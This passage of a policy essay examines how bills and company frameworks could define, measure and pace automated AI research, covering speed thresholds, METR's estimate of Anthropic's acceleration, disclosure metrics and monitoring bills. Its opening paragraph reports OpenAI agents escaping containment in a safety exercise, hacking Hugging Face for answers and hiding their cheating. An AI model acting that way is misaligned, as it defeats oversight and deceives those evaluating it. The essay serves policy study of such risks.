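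Some existing systems may already be able to deceive. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. A prosecutor could cite this as evidence that a system nobody would call superintelligent has at least one precursor.

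The sponsors' first summary also counted a system as superintelligent if it "can easily be modified to exhibit" the necessary capabilities. News reports on the introduced bill do not repeat the phrase, so it may have been dropped, like "match or exceed". Without it, a company could train a superintelligent model, train it slightly further to refuse difficult tasks, and claim that the product is lawful because it does not exhibit those capabilities, even though the extra training can be cheap to undo.

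American gun law has a similar phrase. A weapon counts as a machine gun if someone can "readily" restore it to automatic fire, and in 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that a gun needing about eight hours' work in a properly equipped machine shop met this test. Courts could likewise ask how much time, money and skill it would take to modify a model.

Automated research makes that question much harder. Suppose that turning a model into a superintelligence would take a thousand engineers two years, which nobody would call easy. If the model could do the same work itself in a month, the company would only have to give it the computers and tell it to start. If that counts as easy, the phrase bans any model that is good enough at self-improvement, even though the definition never mentions self-improvement. A model could also become unlawful without being changed, because someone else had built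 a better research agent that could modify it.

### The interim pause

The American bill would also pause work on advanced AI immediately. According to Stan, the pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

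The condition for ending the pause depends on people who may not want to meet it. Congress could prolong the pause for years by underfunding the department. A president who opposed the pause could try to end it by declaring a small office fully staffed and issuing brief rules, though someone would probably challenge this in court.

The pause applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, so research on smaller models could continue. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly reduction in computing needs for MIRI's draft treaty. At that rate, two years of progress would let a training run just below the threshold match one that would have taken about 9 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. The pause therefore needs the ban on precursors to stop agents from doing this research. Without that ban, a company could use the pause to automate the search for more efficient methods, then apply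 them to a large model as soon as the pause ended.

### A speed limit on progress

People can also object to the pace of AI progress without knowing where it will end. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* that automated research could advance AI faster than people can measure what models can do and develop and test safeguards. A speed limit would address that worry directly. None of the bills contains one, but two companies have written thresholds that a legislature could copy.

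OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* uses a speed threshold as one of the two signs of its Critical level for self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it causes a "generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace continues "sustainably for several months". The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024.

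The 20-week figure depends on which dates are used. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. The step from o1 to o3 therefore took 14 weeks from preview to announcement, or 31 weeks from preview to release. A fifth of those periods is a little under three weeks or a little over six. A company that produced a new generation every five weeks would meet the threshold based on the 31-week period, but not the one based on the 14-week period or the four weeks in OpenAI's own example.

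Waiting for several months also delays confirmation that a company has crossed the threshold. If "several" means three, a company moving at five times the 2024 pace would make 65 weeks' worth of progress at the 2024 rate in the 13 weeks before anyone could confirm the crossing. OpenAI calls the measure a lagging indicator, which is why the framework pairs it with a test for a superhuman research scientist. The delay would matter more if faster progress caused further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation from Anthropic's recent pace leads to superintelligence within a year, so a three-month wait could take up a quarter of the time available.

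Anthropic's threshold is much lower. By Cotra's account, it applies when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from more computing power or other inputs. Doubling the speed would cut OpenAI's 20-week generation to 10 weeks, which would meet Anthropic's threshold if AI automation was the cause, but OpenAI's threshold is four weeks.

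In case F, agents doing safety research find a method overnight that cuts the cost of training to a quarter. If costs normally fall to a third each year, that is about 15 months of ordinary progress. OpenAI's threshold would probably not count it, because one jump is not a sustained pace. A simple monthly cap would count it, and would equally penalise a human researcher who made the same discovery.

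### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public attempt to measure such a speed. It took 11 weeks and the equivalent of two or three full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

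The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

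METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A regulator would need to know which is right, because if the first is, Anthropic has probably sped up less than it seems to have.

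Suppose a law capped acceleration at a factor of two. The outcome of a case against Anthropic would depend on who had the burden of proof, because the confidence interval extends well above and below the cap. A prosecutor could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Anthropic had exceeded the cap. If the law instead required the company to show that it was below two, Anthropic would have trouble doing so with the same data.

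Anthropic's statements show how much can depend on a small difference in the estimated speedup. In August, it told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document was less certain. The central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

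The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now. It tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the 1.9 estimate, AI would then have raised the pace from 1 to 1.72, and other factors would have added the remaining 0.18. A rule that capped AI's own contribution at a doubling would leave Anthropic some room. But Anthropic's threshold counts overall progress if AI is plausibly the cause, so it includes the 0.18 and the company is almost at the limit.

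In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's survey of employees provided little evidence about the level of risk because of problems with its sample and wording. METR had also found in earlier research that it was difficult to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking much of this. METR says the company wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible and fits the purpose of a speed limit, since publishing the methods might speed up other developers. But a regulator would need a legal right to see the evidence and a way to use it in court without making it public.

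Salvaggio doubts that the benchmarks measure the right thing, because developers train models specifically on tasks that a computer can mark. A rising score need not mean that the models are getting better at the rest of research. Salvaggio also notes that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale. The company had a financial reason to make its progress look fast, but it also had a reason to make it look slow, since crossing its own threshold brings extra duties. A statutory speed limit would give it a much stronger reason to look slow.

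### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal measure of capability kept rising at the same rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

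AI can become a major factor in a laboratory's research without speeding up its progress. Suppose a laboratory's best model gains 10 points in a year through the work of its human researchers. The next year, good ideas are harder to find, so the researchers add only 6 points, but AI agents add another 4. This would not trigger a limit on the speed of progress, but it would count as a large change under a rule on how much research AI does. The laboratory might also depend more on its agents than one that had doubled its pace by buying more chips.

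Newer models may also have changed the situation between October and the interview. Drafters face the problem that nobody can rerun the year at Google DeepMind without AI to see what would have happened. Whoever explains a gain therefore has some freedom to choose the cause. Under a rule like Anthropic's, attributing the gain to computing power, as Google DeepMind did with Argon, would put a fast model outside the threshold. That explanation may well be correct for Argon, but a regulator would need to be able to tell when it was wrong.

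### Holding the frontier still

A rule could avoid the question of cause by trying to stop the frontier from moving at all. Jeremy Howard (2026) suggested that only the leading laboratory should stop using its top model for frontier work. This rule would restrict one company's activity to produce an outcome for the whole industry. Howard argued that it would freeze the frontier and prevent a dangerous imbalance of power.

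An example with two labs shows that only the second claim is correct. Suppose Lab A's best model scores 100 and Lab B's scores 90. A lab gains 5 points a month if it may use the best available model for research. If it may not, it gains 1 point a month from its people and older tools. An official ranking at the end of each month determines which lab leads.

| End of month | Lab A | Lab B | Who may not use its top model next month |
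|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | A |
| 1 | 101 | 95 | A |
| 2 | 102 | 100 | A |
| 3 | 103 | 105 | B |
| 4 | 108 | 106 | A |
| 5 | 109 | 111 | B |
| 6 | 114 | 112 | A |

The best score barely rises while B catches up. After that the two laboratories take turns overtaking each other, and the best score rises by 3 points a month. Over six months it goes from 100 to 114, compared with 130 if A could have used its own model throughout. The rule cuts progress by about half in this example. It also shrinks the gap between the laboratories from 10 points to 2, as Howard wanted.

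To keep the frontier from advancing, the rule would also have to stop B from passing A, and A's researchers from making progress by hand. In effect, it would forbid anyone from building a model better than the current best. Such a cap would need a reliable test of which model is better, and would make a special rule for the leader unnecessary.

Howard's wording also depends on a ranking, which can only include models that the rankers know about. Lab A could keep its strongest model unreleased, let its second-best rank first, and continue using the secret one for research. If Lab A obeyed the rule honestly, it would have to share its best model with a competitor and stop using it for its own frontier work. It would then have less reason to pay for the next model, and that lost incentive might slow the frontier more than the research restriction itself.

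## What a regulator would have to measure to apply these definitions

Like Howard's ranking, the other rules depend on facts that outsiders mostly can't see. Two proposals from August 2026 would collect some of them. One is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, the bill from Whitesides and Harrigan. The other is a set of 23 recommendations from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

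| Fact | Rules that depend on it | What the Monitoring Act would collect | What IFP wants companies to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| What unreleased models can do | Bans on research ability | Test results for models that developers submit before release | Gaps between internal and public models |
| How much of the research AI does | UK bill ("to a substantial extent") | Company metrics, on request | AI use, research staffing and computing power |
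| Whether a person approved the work | UK bill, red-line statements | Estimates of work without human review | How often people review each type of task |
| Why progress has sped up | Speed thresholds | Nothing specific | A breakdown of the sources of progress |

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The sponsors introduced the bill on 27 August, and it went to the House science committee, according to OurCongress' *H.R. 10180* (2026). The bill would give new duties to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

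The 20 August text of the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) has no definitions section, and "self-improving" appears only in the title. Its closest equivalent to a definition is a reference to an ability "to autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of an artificial intelligence system". The system being researched or developed can be any AI system, so the phrase covers the two models in case D as well as a model that works on itself.

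NIST would have to track trends in this ability and include it in any test of a frontier model before release. NIST could agree to run such a test only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped build the model. Under the text, NIST could request, for example, a metric that the developer keeps "in the ordinary course of business", or an estimate of how much of the work AI did "without human review", along with the method behind the estimate.

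The disclosure rule omits the word "autonomously" and covers any AI that helped to "facilitate" the research, so it includes the engineer's assistant in case A. This breadth does little harm in a bill that only gathers information. Casar's "skinny bill" has no text yet, but if he used the same wording for a ban, it would forbid most current AI engineering.

"Without human review" is also a different test from the one in the UK bill, under which a prosecutor would need to know whether anyone had approved each stage beforehand. The American figure would not show this. In case C, an engineer reads the agents' results in the morning, so a company could report the whole night's work as reviewed. The American text doesn't define "review" either.

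A company can also avoid disclosing a metric by not keeping one. NIST could still ask for an estimate, but the text doesn't clearly require a developer to create one. A standard form for all developers would fix this and let NIST compare companies.

The larger weakness is that a developer has to disclose information only if it signs a testing agreement. Harrigan presented this as a virtue, promising on Capitol Releases to track developments "without putting new mandates on American companies". If a developer dislikes the terms, it can decline to sign, and NIST then gets neither the test nor the metrics. The bill contains no penalty for refusing, though doing so might hurt the developer politically. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that President Trump set up a voluntary testing scheme by executive order in June and that OpenAI promised to comply.

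NIST would also be testing abilities that are becoming harder to measure as they grow, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models.

### Models that never leave the building

Rep. George Whitesides's office justifies the bill partly by saying that the public does not always see a laboratory's most advanced systems. The bill only partly solves this problem. NIST could ask how an unreleased model contributed to a released one, but a pre-release test would never cover a model that a company used solely for research and did not plan to release. Even a short delay before the government learns of a model can matter. Transformer quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic staff had Mythos for about a month before the US government knew of it.

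A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), defines 20 terms at the start, but neither automated research nor self-improvement is among them. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. Khanna's plan might exclude it too. The draft would direct CAISI to track progress towards "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence", but that clause doesn't name the milestones.

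The draft's audits might cover automated research more directly than its definitions do. According to Transformer, licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate and whether the developer follows them. An auditor could reasonably ask who supervises the research agents. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's part on audits and transparency into a separate bill in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. According to IFP, the bill would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours.

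IFP also quotes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a June bill that comes much closer to defining automated research. It would require reports about an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The phrase "when unprompted" may make this definition too narrow, because companies prompt their agents to do research, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude the chip port. A model could automate most of a laboratory's work without ever doing so unprompted. If the drafters meant "without detailed instructions", they should use that phrase instead.

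### Where routine development ends

Two experts with full access to the logs might still interpret them differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. According to its report, some observers see the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

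The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) set up its initiative on recursive self-improvement in August 2026 to work on this problem, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute and with a grant of $875,000, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Krystal Jackson, who leads the research, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can be a harmless assistant in one laboratory and run the experiments in another. IST acknowledges that there is "no consensus" on what the new oversight should look like.

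The Chinese essay *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (Huxiu, July 2026) divides AI's role in research into five levels, with safeguards that get stricter at each level.

| Level | What the AI does | Safeguards | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | None beyond existing rules | A |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs | B |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes structures | Limited access to resources, outside testing | C |
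| 4 | Does most of the research process | Special licence, continuous audit | C, if most projects work this way |
| 5 | Runs the full improvement loop | No unsupervised development; international review of every experiment | None |

The essay reserves the top level for a loop in which AI finds a weakness, proposes and makes a change, has the change independently evaluated, and needs less human help each round. By that standard, it classes the publicly known examples as partial or weak self-improvement. It also proposes that no single system should control every step, so in case D someone other than the first model would have to evaluate the second model's work.

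The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is fairly practical to apply. An inspector can read the instructions and see whether a person fixed the goal, as with "make this kernel faster", or left the agents to choose what to try. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is much harder to apply, because the inspector needs to know what counts as "most" of the research.

### What the companies count

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed figures on this. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks that researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. Although it is fair to count these tasks as successes,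 it would be misleading to count them as automated.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers staff time, AI use and research output. In October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

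The average combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If monitoring made up four fifths of a sample and serving code the rest, the overall rate would be about 68%. With the proportions reversed, the same agents would succeed at about 36%. A company could therefore change its reported rate just by changing which tasks it gives to agents.

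These figures also leave out work that researchers didn't give to agents. If researchers handed over half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate would mean that agents did 23% of that work unaided. The success rate could even fall as agents improved, because researchers would trust them with harder tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers people "central to AI development".

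At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes needed human input and about 12% needed none. Anthropic's 80% figure, which Salvaggio cites, measures only the share of merged code that AI wrote. Because the two companies measure different things, both the 12% and the 80% could be true of the same laboratory.

### One laboratory, six percentages

Suppose a laboratory spends a month preparing and training a new model. It merges 100,000 lines of code, and agents write 80% of them, the same share as at Anthropic. Its agents do 3.1 workdays for every day that a person works, which was the ratio at OpenAI in mid-August. It gives agents 200 tasks, and they finish 46% of them without help.

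The other numbers are invented. Agents design 70 of 100 small experiments, each using one unit of computing power. People design the final training run, which uses 900 units. During the month the laboratory also makes 20 decisions about which ideas to pursue, drop or scale up, and leaves one of those decisions to the agents.

| Unit counted | Agents' part | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 80,000 | 100,000 | 80% |
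| Workdays | 310 | 410 | 76% |
| Small experiments designed | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| Tasks finished unaided | 92 | 200 | 46% |
| Computing power used on their designs | 70 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Decisions about direction | 1 | 20 | 5% |

If a law set the limit at half, the laboratory would break it on three of these measures and comply on the other three. The figure for computing power would jump from 7% to 70% if the laboratory argued that the final run was production, not research. The task figure is also easy to change. If agents fail at a four-hour task, the laboratory can split it into four one-hour tasks, and the agents might finish three. The automated share would then rise from zero to 75%, though the work is the same.

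The choice of unit also affects estimates of how much agents speed up research. If agents did a share *s* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. An 80% share would make it five times as fast, a 46% share about 1.9 times and a 5% share about 1.05 times. But the formula is right only if *s* is the share of time that people would otherwise have spent on the work. Lines of code are a poor guide to that share, because agents may write a thousand lines where a person would have written fifty or none. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is hard to reconcile with using the company's 80% figure as *s*, which would imply a fivefold speedup.

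OpenAI's estimates of human time are closer to what the formula measures, although a classifier has to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. People can still be in control when AI does a high share of the work. IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The remaining 1% might include choosing what to research and when to stop, or it might include only paperwork.

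To find out who directs the research, a regulator would have to count decisions. OpenAI has tried something similar, using a classification from the research group Epoch AI that divides research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase and found that high-level planning made up a very small fraction. But it measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. A decision to cancel a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines, so planning could include a large share of the important decisions despite its small share of the tokens.

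One of IFP's proposed metrics handles this better. It compares the computing power used for experiments that AI designed with the power used for those that people designed. Companies already track their computing power closely, and experiments that use more of it usually matter more. The regulator would still have to decide whether to include the final run and who "designed" an experiment that an agent proposed and an engineer amended. I would therefore collect this figure alongside a random sample of decisions, with records of who made and approved each one.

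### Why the companies' employees asked for tools

The difficulty of measuring automated research helps explain why Pacing the Frontier calls for tools to pace "automated AI development" rather than a ban. The statement appeared on 28 July with 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. It does not define "automated AI development", and it does not yet call for anyone to slow down.

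Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals and could not prove to them that it had slowed. A neutral body with a reliable way to check could hold every company to the same rule. This is a good reason to build tools for checking, but the companies, several of whose leaders are signatories, should still publish what they already know.

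IFP finds the word "pacing" too vague and proposes a conditional version. CAISI would write guidelines on which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, society's defences or wider use of existing AI. IFP gives no figure for the threshold. It doesn't think current automation justifies these measures, but wants the plan ready in case progress suddenly speeds up.

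IFP would keep the publication of research metrics voluntary and limit legal duties to areas such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection. It argues that leading companies already know much of the technical information. But a company close to a threshold would have the strongest motive to stop publishing, and Anthropic has already redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. OpenAI goes further than IFP and argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Requiring confidential reports to CAISI would be a reasonable minimum, since it would protect trade secrets without making the government rely on companies' goodwill.

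These assessments need not cost much. If each took as much work as METR's at Anthropic, about nine people could assess four companies every quarter. IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff, some of them placed inside AI companies, and at least $84 million a year. Access to the evidence would limit a regulator much more than staff numbers would.

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026) calls on the laboratories to set up a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government, through joint negotiation and with independent verification. The companies would then have to agree on a unit for measuring automation, and each would have reason to prefer the one that made its own research look least automated.

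Such a framework would have to track how computing power is divided among models as well as the total, as a restriction at OpenAI shows. On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%. This offset about 85% of the drop, so an inspector who checked only the total would hardly have noticed the restriction.
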